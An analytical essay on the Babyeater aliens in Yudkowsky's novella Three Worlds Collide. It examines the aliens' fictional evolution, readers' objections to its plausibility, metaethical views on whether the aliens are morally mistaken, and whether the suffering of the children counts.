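# The Babyeater dilemma in "Three Worlds Collide": may humans override alien values?

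## Who the Babyeaters are and what the human crew learns

*Three Worlds Collide* is a science-fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He serialised its eight chapters on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about self-deception and errors of reasoning, posting about one a day from 30 January 2009. It is now on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the story, a human starship crew meets the Babyeaters, crystalline aliens who eat most of their own children and consider this the core of morality. The humans have the stronger ship and have to decide whether to use it.

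Yudkowsky's stated purpose was to illustrate some points on "naturalistic metaethics" and other matters of rational conduct. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A naturalistic metaethics explains this using only the world that the sciences describe, without a separate realm of moral facts. An alien species suits the purpose well because its scientists can agree with ours about physics and probability even though its moral feelings have a quite different history.

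### The facts of the case

The first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, opens at the site of a recent nova, where the human ship meets an alien vessel that has also come to look at it. The aliens transmit a vast quantity of data, apparently a sizeable part of their network, and leave their defences down. Akon, the human ship's leader, keeps the human defences down too. He replies with texts and recordings from the human archive, leaving out the engineering behind any technology less than about a hundred years old. A program translates the alien material with an estimated 70 per cent confidence. It translates part of the first message as "YOU HAVE NOT KICKED US / THEREFORE YOU EAT BABIES", and the crew laughs.

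A day later, the crew has read more of the aliens' archive and is no longer laughing. Akon asks for any reasonable interpretation in which the aliens do not eat their children. The ship's psychologist, now humanity's first Xenopsychologist, can offer none unless the entire archive is fiction. The recordings show adults chasing tiny figures across a field of sharp rocks, catching them and swallowing them. A parent may spawn a hundred children, and only one survives this process, called the winnowing.

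"Babies" is a mistranslation, and "preteens" would be closer. The Babyeater brain is much smaller and denser than the human one, so the children have full-sized brains in very small bodies. They talk with flickering internal lights, as the whole species does. They run from the adults, protest when caught and scream as they are eaten. Yudkowsky is explicit that the children are sentient at the time, and later chapters add that they die slowly. Summaries that say the Babyeaters eat their young before they become sentient are wrong, and they describe a much easier case. Eating non-sentient young comes up only later, in a settlement that another species proposes.

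The parents love these children, and Babyeater doctrine stresses this because a parent who felt nothing would be giving nothing up. The species no longer needs to cull its young. The surplus children would once have starved, but when the Babyeaters became a technological civilisation, they could have altered themselves to bear one child at a time, and they declined. Scarcity explains how the practice began, but it is not among their present reasons for continuing it. One commenter on the first chapter drew this distinction in reply to a reader who thought the aliens' basic value was sacrifice for the group. The commenter said that benefit to the group explains how the Babyeaters came to have their value, but the value itself is that eating babies is good.

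That other species, which the crew comes to know as the Superhappies, arrives soon after in a ship far more advanced than anything the humans or the Babyeaters could build. The Superhappies have abolished their own pain and want to abolish everyone's, and their demands drive the second half of the novella and both of its endings. The dilemma about the Babyeaters is complete before the Superhappies arrive.

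### How eating children came to mean "good"

The Xenopsychologist reconstructs the Babyeaters' history for the crew. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of offspring in a season, as many fish do. When they were about as intelligent as chimpanzees, they began to farm crystal, and the adults formed tribes to guard their land. Each tribe kept and fed its young in a common pen but could not grow enough crystal for all of them. A tribe that culled the young raised more survivors, since each remaining child got more food and attention. But no single parent had a reason to contribute fewer children, because a parent who put more into the pen was likely to have more survive.

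This is the difficulty that makes group selection, the evolution of traits that cost the individual and benefit the group, so rare in nature. Yudkowsky had set out the mathematics a little over a year earlier in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). A gene for restraint can spread only if

C / B < F_ST

where C is the cost to the animal that restrains itself, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who benefit. The condition is demanding. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which restraint costs 3 per cent of fitness, groups have 25 members, and a group made up wholly of altruists does twice as well as a wholly selfish one. Even on those generous terms altruists only manage to coexist with the selfish. Double the size of the groups, or double the cost, and the selfish type takes over entirely.

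The Babyeaters overcame this inequality by punishing cheaters. A parent who hid a child, or went easier on its own children during the winnowing, was treated as human tribes treat traitors, so individuals no longer gained by cheating. Enforcing the winnowing was the species' first great group norm, and the emotions that supported it were its first moral emotions. As Babyeater societies grew more complex, the same circuitry came to support honour, friendship and concern for the tribe. Hence the Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and the symbol for "wrong" is also the symbol for "mercy". This explains the puzzling first message, in which the Babyeaters presumed that the humans ate babies because they had done something good by holding their fire.

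### Why they are hard to dismiss as villains

Much else about the Babyeaters is admirable. The science-fiction writer Peter Watts called their civilisation "peaceful, scientific, and undeniably moral" in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), a blog review he wrote while chapters of the novella were still coming out. He also noticed how much trouble the crew has saying why baby-eating is wrong. Watts compared the story to something Jonathan Swift might have written with a background in game theory, a line Yudkowsky later put at the top of the novella's page. The comparison only partly fits. Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends, in apparent seriousness, that the Irish poor sell their children as food, and readers are meant to recoil from the man proposing it. Yudkowsky's readers are meant to be horrified by the practice but still feel some respect for those who follow it.

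The Babyeaters believe that stories exist to stimulate the moral instincts, so all their stories are about sacrifice and loss. They write science fiction, and nearly all the aliens in it eat their own children. In the few stories where the aliens don't, they are monsters who breed like bacteria, hate all art and beauty, and have to be exterminated. The Babyeaters are also honest, at least in their dealings with the human ship. They hand over their archive unasked, hold their fire even after learning what humans are, and write a long, sincere argument to persuade the humans.

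Until they had the scientific method, the Babyeaters fought every war to total extermination. Science gave them the idea that a large group of people who all get something wrong have probably made a "reasonable mistake" from too little data, and need not be killed for it. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, but this idea and a formal theory of probability were enough to bring a world peace that has lasted for centuries. In the last war before that peace, the users of science killed everyone who rejected it. Babyeater society still executes individual heretics, because it holds that a lone deviant is inherently flawed rather than reasonably mistaken.

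### Could such a species evolve?

Readers began to question the biology within hours of the first chapter. The most persistent was Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, who asked why the tribes had not given each family its own pen. Parents could then feed their young from their own share and have only as many as they could feed. Many animals on Earth favour their own offspring, and the Babyeaters must have been able to do so too, since some of them tried to hide their own children from the winnowing. Shulman thought separate pens would be much simpler to evolve than the complex social behaviour needed to kill the tribe's children impartially. A common pen also lets parents cheat in a second way, by doing less of the farming and letting their neighbours feed their young.

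Yudkowsky replied that evolution often misses improvements that look easy. His premise was that group selection can take hold among creatures who already track one another's reputations, who punish those who fail to punish, and whose tribes fight wars of extermination. In such a tribe, the others will treat a parent who starts feeding its own young selectively as a defector. A beaten tribe also leaves no survivors to carry its genes into the victors' population. Babyeaters are not divided into males and females, so their wars have no equivalent of human wars in which the victors kill the men and spare the women.

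Shulman answered with the example of a tribe whose members put 90 per cent of their effort into breeding and 10 per cent into food. They produce 5,000 young but only enough food for 30. If a gene appears that inclines its carriers to punish anyone who contributes too little food, effort shifts from producing young for the adults to eat towards feeding young who will live. Every member then tends to have more surviving children and the tribe tends to win its wars, so selection should favour the new gene more strongly than it favours winnowing. As the gene spreads, the winnowing shrinks. Shulman allowed that some baby-eating might persist, but not the slaughter of nearly every child.

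Yudkowsky objected that a tribe would save very little by bearing fewer infants if infants take few resources to produce and the heavy demand begins with the growth spurt just after the age of winnowing. He also objected that the first carriers of the new norm would suddenly judge their neighbours wicked, and the neighbours would throw them out. Shulman pointed out that the norm of baby-eating must once have faced the same problem, and that one or two determined punishers can bring a whole group into line with credible threats.

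Shulman has the stronger argument, though he claimed only that the Babyeaters are unlikely. He wrote that there is "no contradiction, but there is a probabilistic surprise". Yudkowsky nearly agreed. He admitted that he needed baby-eating aliens, so he "wrote the bottom line first" and added the explanation afterwards. In real life, he said, he would have to rethink the matter from scratch. His 2007 essay had criticised the early group selectionists for the same practice of choosing a conclusion and then finding biology to fit it. A novelist can do this, as long as nobody treats the result as a forecast.

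Yudkowsky offered one piece of laboratory evidence. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly selected the groups with the fewest adults. According to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, the beetles responded by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), could not find this result in the paper Yudkowsky links. The paper's chart shows less cannibalism of eggs and larvae in the low-population lines than in the controls, and nothing about females in particular. Carlsmith wondered whether the result came from another paper, which is possible. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, summarise Wade's experiments as showing more cannibalism where small groups were favoured and less where large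 ones were. Even if that summary is right, the experiments give the story little support, because Babyeater tribes win their wars by raising more adults. That resembles selection for large groups, the condition under which cannibalism fell.

Shulman objected that very improbable beings make poor warnings about how far alien values might depart from human ones. That objection is fair if the Babyeaters are meant as a warning. He did not doubt the general danger. He guessed that a large share of all evolved civilisations arise through evolutionary paths at least as abhorrent, and he wanted an example that was both more likely and worse. Yudkowsky did not want a worse one. He said that if the Babyeaters were orcs, the story would be simple, because the humans would just fight them.

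The moral questions, however, ask what would be true of such a species if it existed, and what humans might do about it. An unlikely evolutionary history barely affects those questions, and neither does the impossibility of the ships' faster-than-light travel. The exception is an argument made by some readers, including a commenter on Watts's post, that the origin of Babyeater morality is a reason to distrust the Babyeaters' own judgement of what they do. That argument relies on the invented history, so it can be no more plausible than that history.

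The Lady Sensory, the officer in charge of the ship's sensors, raises the first moral question almost at once when she asks whether the crew could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The ship's Confessor, a guardian of sanity who may advise and restrain the others but not lead them, gently replies, "I don't believe that's how it works." Whether he is right depends in part on the nature of moral claims. Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone, human or alien, thinks or feels about them. Moral relativism holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of some group or person. A realist can hold that the Babyeaters are mistaken about the winnowing, as they might be about the age of a star. A relativist who uses each species' standards as the measure would say that the winnowing is right by the Babyeaters' standards and wrong by ours,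 and that there is no further fact about which side is correct.

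## Are the Babyeaters mistaken about right and wrong?

In the second chapter of *Three Worlds Collide*, while the crew is still quarrelling over whether to attack, the Babyeaters send two megabytes of text to persuade humans to eat their own children. The argument is written in something like verse. The crew's literature expert thinks parts of it use a constant number of light pulses for each step of the argument, in the hope that the human translator will turn it into a poem. The Babyeaters say they are arguing from universal principles, because mere instincts might differ from star to star.

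### The argument from survival

The Babyeaters' main argument is that a species that bears many young and kills nearly all of them puts its young under stronger selection than a species that bears few. Stronger selection makes a species evolve faster and therefore survive longer. Since evolution and survival matter everywhere, they conclude that any species has reason to bear children by the hundred and eat almost all of them.

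The ship's pilot asks whether the Babyeaters have ever tried spawning thousands. The Xenopsychologist replies that their bioengineering could easily manage it, but they have not done it. The Lady Sensory points out that humans already select among millions of sperm and hundreds of eggs, which is much stronger selection than the winnowing. She suggests that the Babyeaters may not have understood this because they have no sperm or eggs; two parents join for days and build each child together from their own bodies. Perhaps, she says, they could work out an equivalent and use that instead. The Xenopsychologist, exasperated, answers that the Babyeaters were eating babies millions of years before they knew what evolution was.

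If faster evolution were really the Babyeaters' reason, they would want more of whatever speeds it up, and they would welcome a substitute for eating their children that worked better. They show no interest in spawning more, and the Xenopsychologist does not expect them to want a substitute. The argument is a rationalisation. This does not make its conclusion false, since people often give bad arguments for true beliefs. But the argument also has a gap that no discovery about selection could fill. Every species evolves, but it does not follow that every mind ranks the long survival of its kind above the lives of its children. A human who accepted all the biology could still prefer to evolve slowly.

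The Babyeaters also cite as authorities humans who praise sacrifice and loyalty, environmentalists who call for population control, and Adolf Hitler, whom they take for an eminent legalist because humans put him in charge of a country. These citations show how little the Babyeaters understand what those humans meant, although looking for premises the other side already accepts is a sensible way to persuade someone. Akon admits he had thought of composing a similar message to the Babyeaters. The Xenopsychologist doubts that anyone could convince them that eating babies "was not a babyeating thing".

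This double failure counts against one ambitious form of moral realism. The 2010 LessWrong post *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* defines "strong moral realism" as the view that almost all beings, given enough computing power and accurate science, would agree on how the universe ought to be. The Babyeaters have science, a formal theory of probability and evident goodwill, yet they do not change their view. They are fictional, so they prove nothing about real minds, but Yudkowsky has a more general reason to expect such cases. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that the range of possible minds is too wide for any moral argument to persuade all of them. Our moral arguments would not persuade a mind that wanted only to maximise the number of paperclips, for example.

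Most realists claim less than this. The 2010 post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who cited a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism. The post replied that few of those realists would accept the strong version. An ordinary realist can say that the Babyeaters are wrong and that nobody will ever convince them.

### The different-questions view

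The Confessor offers another diagnosis in the fourth chapter. After the Superhappies condemn humanity for tolerating pain, Akon asks him in private whether humanity took a wrong path. The Confessor answers that neither alien species is evidence of that. He says the Babyeaters are looking for the baby-eating thing to do and the Superhappies for the super happy thing to do. "They are not asking the same question we are," he says, no matter which of their words the translator matches to the human "should".

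Akon studied metaethics at sixteen so that he would never let God or some basic moral fact override his own scruples. That gives him little comfort now, as he wonders why humans only partly numb the hand of a screaming child with a broken finger. The Confessor asks whether he would prefer a life of constant sex, free of pain and sorrow. When Akon says "Not... really," the Confessor replies, "You have judged. What else is there?"

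The theory comes from Yudkowsky's own 2008 essays on metaethics. *The Meaning of Right* begins with a child tied to a railway track. If we should save the child, then we should flip the switch that stops the train, pull the string that flips the switch, and press the button that pulls the string. We should do each of these things because it helps save the child's life. If someone then asks why the child should live, Yudkowsky thinks we can only spell out what "should" meant all along. It stands for an enormous standard that nobody could write down in full, including whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and whether justice was served. The standard also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. People can therefore be wrong about what is right, as Yudkowsky thinks our ancestors were when they believed they should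 enslave defeated enemies.

A standard of this kind can make a claim true without any special moral ingredient in the world. Yudkowsky compares it with arithmetic. If we count off seventeen objects in fives, two are left over. That remainder is not a physical property of the objects, like electric charge, but anyone who says it is three is mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is the same general kind of property, though vastly more complicated.

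The standard is also fixed. Yudkowsky explains this with the word "sexy", which we can treat as a function of two things, an observer and the person observed, so that the answer changes with the observer. Or we can settle on one observer's taste and treat it as a function of the person observed alone. He says that "right" works in the second way:

right(situation), and not right(judge, situation)

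Suppose someone slips a man a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill, but killing would still be wrong, because whether it is wrong doesn't depend on what he wants.

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles but cannot say what makes a heap correct. The reader can work out that their word "correct" applies to heaps with a prime number of pebbles. The Pebblesorters have fought over a heap of 1957 pebbles, which is incorrect because 1957 is 19 times 103. A human who has spotted the pattern can agree with them about every heap and still have no wish to sort pebbles. The Pebblesorters make mistakes about heaps and can correct one another, but they are not mistaken about what is right, because they are not trying to find that out.

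Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the Babyeaters in the 2010 discussion. He said the translation program mistranslates their word as "morality". With a correct translation, the Babyeaters would accept our account of what is moral, we would accept theirs of what counts as babyeating, and both would agree that different considerations move the two species. On this view, the Babyeaters do something terribly wrong without having a false belief about right and wrong.

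### One sentence on three views

A human can say "eating the children is right" in English, and a Babyeater can say something in its own language that might be translated into the same words.

| View | The human's sentence | The Babyeater's sentence | If a pill made all humans want to eat children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism, supposing the winnowing is in fact wrong | False | False | Still wrong |
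| Moral relativism, with each species' standards as the measure | False by human standards | True by Babyeater standards | Right by the new human standards |
| Different-questions view | False | True, but about babyeating | Still wrong |

The last column shows why Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist. In the 2010 discussion, he said a relativist would claim that eating babies would be right if we wanted to do it, which he rejects. Another participant suggested that we should follow our preferences rather than the Babyeaters' simply because they are ours. Yudkowsky answered that we should save children because children should live, be happy and have fun. That reason does not refer to humans. The make-up of human brains explains why the reason moves us, but it is not part of what makes saving the child right.

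Several participants still thought Yudkowsky was a relativist. One accepted that "right", as Yudkowsky uses it, is a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every situation we imagine, including one where humans have changed. But this participant argued that Yudkowsky had picked this standard from countless others by looking at human brains, and that no neutral argument could get a Babyeater to care about it. Another said that Yudkowsky uses "morality" for what other relativists would call the morality that humans actually have.

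This dispute is partly about terminology. The case of the pill does separate Yudkowsky from a relativist who ties rightness to whatever a species currently wants. But both agree that a Babyeater could know every fact, follow every argument and keep eating children, so neither view supports the claim that the Babyeaters have overlooked something about right and wrong.

### Recognising a fact or choosing a definition

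In 2019 a LessWrong reader asked what people should learn about ethics from the Babyeaters. Another reader suggested thinking of an ethical system as a rule that ranks every possible outcome. Humans, Babyeaters and Superhappies follow different rules. If we label one of these rules "moral", it becomes an objective fact that the others are not moral. A third reader asked whether Yudkowsky, when he calls one particular standard moral, is recognising something already true of it or stipulating what "moral" means. If he is stipulating, his choice of standard looks arbitrary, and his argument needs it not to be.

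*The Meaning of Right* contains material for a reply. Yudkowsky asks people who think they know nothing about morality how they can tell that it isn't just doing whatever Emperor Ming says. They reject the suggestion at once, so they must already know something about what they mean by "morality". English speakers were using the word "right" long before Yudkowsky had a theory of it, so in describing its meaning he is, to that extent, recognising a fact.

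But this is a fact about our word "right". A thoughtful Babyeater could examine its own word in the same way and conclude, just as correctly, that it is about eating children. An undecided third party couldn't learn from either discovery which subject to care about. Yudkowsky would say that it makes no sense to ask for a neutral answer, because any question about which subject we *should* care about already uses our standard. He accepts that this reasoning is circular, and says that we can only judge our morality with the morality we have. His position is consistent, but it gives the Babyeater no reason to change.

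### Do the two species really talk past each other?

A participant in the 2010 discussion parodied Yudkowsky's account of the Babyeaters by applying it to Spaniards. The parody makes the absurd claim that when Spaniards and English speakers disagree about ethics, they are really discussing different subjects, and that a translator is wrong to render the Spanish *ética* as "ethics". The participant then removed the language barrier and imagined a defender of slavery who says that morality concerns the proper relationship between the races, while abolitionists are talking about something else called abolitionism. By arguing this way, the defender of slavery can never be contradicted.

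The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a more careful argument of this kind in several papers of the early 1990s, including *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). They were attacking a theory, associated with Richard Boyd, that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. Their example adapts Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is not H₂O. Most philosophers agree that "water" means something different there. Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet whose people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to evaluate actions and decide what to do. But our use of these words is regulated by the consequences of actions, and theirs by duties that hold whatever the consequences. If Boyd's theory were correct, the two peoples would be talking about different things, as with "water",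 and would have nothing to argue about. Horgan and Timmons think it far more natural to say that they mean the same thing by "right" and disagree about what is right.

Their reasoning fits the Babyeaters quite well. Babyeaters use their word for "good" in most of the ways we use ours. They praise and punish by it, and they connect it with honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe. A translator who went by how the word is used would choose "good", as the Xenopsychologist does when she explains the word to the crew. The Babyeaters also seem to think that they and the humans are trying to answer the same question, since they sent the humans two megabytes of verse defending the eating of children. They would have no reason to argue only that eating children is babyeating, which no human denies.

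A defender of the different-questions view can reply that the two species can still conflict even if their words differ in meaning. The philosopher Charles Stevenson used the term "disagreement in attitude" for cases in which people want incompatible things, even if they agree on all the facts. The humans want the children to live and the Babyeaters want to eat them, and that may be the conflict we notice when we feel that the two species disagree. It also matters how similar the two sides are. The Babyeaters are less like us than Horgan and Timmons's twins, who resemble us closely, but more like us than the Pebblesorters, and few people would insist that "correct heap" is the Pebblesorters' term for moral goodness.

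Yudkowsky has a separate answer for Spaniards and abolitionists. Humans share most of their psychology, so when two of them argue about what is right, each is guessing what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Their guesses can conflict because both are about the same thing. This works only if the two people would reach similar conclusions, and Yudkowsky concedes that they might not. If a slaveholder would still defend slavery after a million years of reflection, the view seems to imply that he and the abolitionist were never discussing the same subject. That is hard to believe, and it is the view's weakest point.

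It is also unclear how far a species' values can differ from ours before they stop counting as morality. One LessWrong commenter imagined winged aliens who share most human values but think it wrong for a mother to go on raising her child once it can fly. We could say that these aliens have morality with one unfamiliar rule, or that they have something different that overlaps with morality almost entirely. The Babyeaters raise the same problem on a larger scale, since they, like humans, value honesty and tolerate reasonable mistakes.

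### Would better knowledge change their minds?

DB Ellis, a commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, thought the Babyeaters were simply wrong. Ellis holds an ideal observer theory, on which the correct moral judgement is roughly the one that a fully informed and unbiased observer would make. Ellis thought the Babyeaters fail this test badly, because they rationalise and because the benefits of the winnowing do not come close to outweighing the suffering. Ellis also called the Superhappies' response to "mild" human suffering an overreaction.

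Watts distrusted the words "mild" and "extreme" because he thought how much someone suffers depends on what that person is used to. Two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for some of the world's poor and a hardship for Bill Gates. He thought Ellis could call the Babyeaters simply wrong only if he made human expectations the norm for everyone, and added that groups who have thought this way in the past have rarely done much good.

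Ellis reasonably replied that the measure was meant to be the experience of whoever suffers, not an observer's revulsion. To compare two moral systems, someone would have to know what life is like from the inside for everyone concerned, including the 99 per cent of Babyeaters who die in the winnowing. This standard is not a human baseline, and Watts's rice example even supports it, because the example depends on how each person experiences the same meal. Ellis also suggested that the Superhappies might use their technology to make the Babyeaters feel what their children feel. Ellis wrote that this "might" break through the rationalisations, or might not be enough, since the Babyeaters are aliens.

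The story gives some reason to doubt that feeling a child's agony would change a Babyeater's mind. Every adult Babyeater survived the winnowing as a child, so the adults already know what it is like to run from their parents, though not what it is like to be eaten. Their doctrine also counts a parent's pain as part of the sacrifice, so a Babyeater who felt the child's agony might conclude that the sacrifice was even greater than it had supposed.

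The ideal observer theory faces this difficulty too. The observer knows how much the children suffer and, being free from bias, does not favour the parents. But neither full information nor impartiality determines how much suffering should count against a sacred duty. If we give the observer human sympathy, it will condemn the winnowing, but then the theory relies on the human standard. If we leave sympathy out, the observer may not condemn anything. Ellis would need an argument that anyone who fully grasps what agony is like must see a reason to stop it. Some realists believe this, and nothing in the story rules it out.

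### Whether "ought" applies to them

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, reached a different conclusion about aliens in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He distinguished judging that someone ought not to do something from judging that they are evil or an enemy. He argued that when we say people ought not to do something, we imply that they have reasons to refrain and that we share the motives those reasons come from. For Harman, these motives come from an implicit agreement, a shared intention to keep to certain rules as long as others do. He imagined beings from outer space who have no concern for human life. We would have every reason to fight them, but Harman thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us.

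Harman and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about the sentence "the Babyeaters ought not to eat their children". Yudkowsky holds that it is true even though the Babyeaters are indifferent to its truth. Harman holds that it is out of place if the Babyeaters have no motive that could give them a reason to stop, although humans may still call the winnowing a horror.

The Babyeaters are not quite like Harman's invaders, because they love their children and so have a motive for sparing them, which they train themselves to overcome. On Harman's account, a human can say that they ought to spare the children only if this motive still gives them a reason when their whole morality consists in defeating it, and his emphasis on agreement suggests that it does not. A human could properly tell the Babyeaters that they ought not to shoot at the human ship, because each crew has held its fire on the understanding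 that the other will do the same. The children run away and the adults catch them, so there is no such understanding between children and parents.

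## Does the suffering of the Babyeater children count?

The Babyeaters who defend the winnowing are adults who survived it, and the children do not yet share their morality. According to the Xenopsychologist, the children lack the adult emotions, including the urge to destroy anyone who breaks the group's rules, and spend their time playing, exploring and trying out new ideas. She says they are a lot like human children. The humans therefore face a conflict within the Babyeater species as well as one between species. The children want to live, so a human who defers to what "the Babyeaters" want is siding with the adults who want to eat them.

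The children's flight shows that they are unwilling, but not that they think the winnowing is wrong. A soldier may desert a war he believes in, and the story never says what the children think of the doctrine. An adult Babyeater could reply that children often resist things they later approve of, as human children scream at vaccinations, and that the one child in a hundred who survives does come to approve. But a vaccination protects the child who receives it, while the children who die in the winnowing get nothing from it and never reach the age at which they would have approved.

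### The Lady Sensory's argument

In the second chapter, Akon says he wants peace, and the Lady Sensory asks what will happen to the children. When the Master of Fandom, the crew's literature expert, starts to tell her that she can't impose human standards on aliens, she slaps him. The Confessor seizes her arm and tells her that violence doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, so the objection still needs an answer. The Master then suggests that the children may want to be eaten. The Xenopsychologist replies that of course they don't, because they run from their parents and evolution would have weeded out any child who wanted to be food.

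Her reply also weakens the Master's first objection. The children protest in their own language, so the humans are not inventing a complaint for them. Deciding whether this protest outweighs the adults' sacred duty requires a standard, whichever way one decides, and the Master has given no reason to prefer the adults' standard.

The Lady Sensory then asks whether it would be right for the Babyeaters to eat human children just because they wanted to. The Lord Pilot says no. She asks what difference it makes that the children are not human, and he says none at all. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

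1. Eating human children would be wrong, even if the Babyeaters wanted to do it.
2. Babyeater children do not differ from human children in any way that matters here.
3. So eating Babyeater children is wrong, even though the Babyeaters want to do it.

The conclusion follows, but the argument can persuade only someone who already accepts the first premise. The Babyeaters would reject it, since they soon urge humans to eat their own young. So the Lady Sensory is showing her crewmates what they must believe about alien children to be consistent.

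The first premise is also open to an objection. In the Lady Sensory's example the Babyeaters would be eating someone else's children, while in the winnowing they eat their own. A defender of the Babyeaters could say that parents have an authority over their young that strangers lack. The Lady Sensory can answer by changing the example to human parents who sincerely believe they must eat their ten-year-olds. Few people would accept that either. We usually justify parents' authority by the good it does their children, and that can't justify eating them.

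### Are the children different in a way that matters?

The Babyeater children differ from human children most obviously in their bodies. One reader of the second chapter thought most people would feel no horror at crystalline creatures eating their young, though they would be outraged if humans did it. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the reader would stop caring about their own mind if someone moved it, with its memories, into a crystalline body. He also asked about a child whose face no longer looked human after burns. Both examples suggest that appearance affects how easily we sympathise with someone, but not whether that person's pain matters. When another reader asked if we should be less revolted by the same death and suffering without the cannibalism, Yudkowsky said we should be exactly as revolted.

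A second possible difference is species membership. Lukas Gloor argues in *Arguments Against Speciesism* (2013) that this cannot matter on its own. If we care about all human suffering, and reject any reasoning that could equally well justify racism, we must care just as much about the same amount of suffering in an animal or an alien. Gloor leaves open whether killing a being painlessly is wrong.

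Some people think intelligence is what matters. One commenter on *Arguments Against Speciesism* was willing to accept a society that farmed human babies, provided its people were content with this, but still condemned the Babyeaters because their victims are intelligent. Someone replied that this view seemed consistent, but that it was hard to see why intelligence should affect whether we care about suffering. The Babyeater children are intelligent and they suffer, so the second premise holds on either view.

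The same features distinguish the winnowing from abortion, which some readers of *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* compared it to. One reader replied that an embryo has no brain, will or feeling, while the Babyeater children have all three and beg for their lives. People who oppose abortion on other grounds will not accept that these features fully explain why killing is wrong, but they have no reason to find the winnowing more acceptable.

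Another commenter on the first chapter instead concluded that when sentient beings are very easy to produce, as they are for parents who can bear a hundred thinking children, nobody will value anyone much just for being sentient. On this view, anyone who wants people to respect sentience would have to hope that minds stay hard to produce, or make them artificially scarce.

This may well be right as a prediction about how societies behave. But how easily a child can be replaced has no bearing on how much she suffers, even if she has ninety-nine siblings. The Babyeaters are also a poor example of the prediction, since their doctrine requires them to love the children they eat. TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide* includes the objection that such love is implausible in a species with such large broods. On this view, a mouse that neglects a runt is not making a noble sacrifice,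 and a Babyeater parent should feel no more for a surplus child than the mouse does for the runt. If that were true, eating the children would not be a sacrifice for their parents, but the children would suffer just as much.

### Removing the pain or the unwillingness

A reader of the third chapter proposed altering the children so that they want to die, do not suffer when they die, or both. These changes help show what makes the winnowing wrong.

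Suppose the children felt no pain but still wanted to live. They would still run and plead, but they would die as if under anaesthetic. This would be a great improvement, but the Lady Sensory's argument would apply almost unchanged, because painlessly killing unwilling human ten-year-olds would be wrong too. Now suppose the children wanted to die but still felt the pain. Someone would have given them that wish for the convenience of those who eat them. If a human cult drugged its children into wanting a slow death, we would count the drugging as a further wrong.

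With both changes, nobody suffers or resists. Many people would still object that the children lose the rest of their lives, and that someone has shaped their desires to make them easier to kill. These objections are more controversial and much less urgent than the objection to suffering. They would disappear only if the children were not sentient, as in the Superhappies' later plan to keep the young non-sentient until after the hunt.

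### Can humans know what crystal aliens feel?

The Ship's Engineer has studied Babyeater brain science, and he reports that swallowed children don't die at once, because the brain is a nugget of hard crystal that resists digestion much better than the rest of the body. A child loses its body and all its senses, and its mind then slowly degrades for about a month. The Engineer thinks the brain is "probably" in quite a lot of pain, and three members of the crew vomit when they hear his report.

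One commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* thought the crew was guessing when it assumed, from a translated database, that pain means to Babyeaters what it means to us. Even humans use pain for pleasure, religious insight and emotional release, and the commenter suggested that the Babyeaters might have a secret doctrine that eaten children go straight to heaven. The commenter also doubted that the crew had correctly interpreted an entire alien archive when the ship's own analysts could not make sense of their own markets after meeting the aliens. Since only the aliens' behaviour was certain, the commenter thought humans would be "overbearing overconfident fools" to rearrange the aliens' civilisation.

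Ellis, the ideal observer theorist, replied that the adults themselves feel intense sympathy for the children. Ellis also said that the archive and the long treatise give the humans enough information, and that readers should accept some implausible devices in a thought experiment.

That last point settles the matter inside the story, but it would not help a real crew. Even so, the sceptic's examples are weak. People who use pain for pleasure or insight have usually chosen it, whereas these children flee. A belief in heaven might console a child, but it would not stop the pain. The adults' acceptance of the winnowing is evidence of their own attitudes, not of what the children feel. If we can observe only behaviour in aliens, the same is true of other people, and we don't usually doubt that a screaming child is in pain.

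The sceptic has a stronger case about the month in the stomach. By then the crew has no behaviour to observe, and the Engineer is inferring pain from a day's reading about an unfamiliar kind of brain. A brain without a body might be in agony, or it might feel nothing. A careful crew would try to find out before acting, but it would not treat the suffering as zero in the meantime, because even a one-in-ten chance of a month's agony is serious when so many children are at risk.

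### How many children are dying

The Lord Pilot says that each year the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children as there are adults. If each child takes a month to die, the number dying at any moment is the yearly rate multiplied by the fraction of a year that each death lasts:

10 children per adult per year × 1/12 of a year ≈ 0.8 children per adult

The story's numbers imply that for every five living adults, about four children are dying in someone's stomach, though the story never gives this figure itself. It also doesn't give the number of adults, but if there were ten billion, more than eight billion children would be dying at once. The result depends heavily on the Engineer's estimate of how long each death takes. Akon later speaks of the children dying "over days", and if death took three days, the figure would fall to about 0.08 dying children per adult.

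If one child survives for every 99 who die, the Pilot's number also implies that about one child reaches adulthood each year for every ten adults already living. Unless adults die just as fast, the population is growing quickly, and the number of dying children is growing with it.

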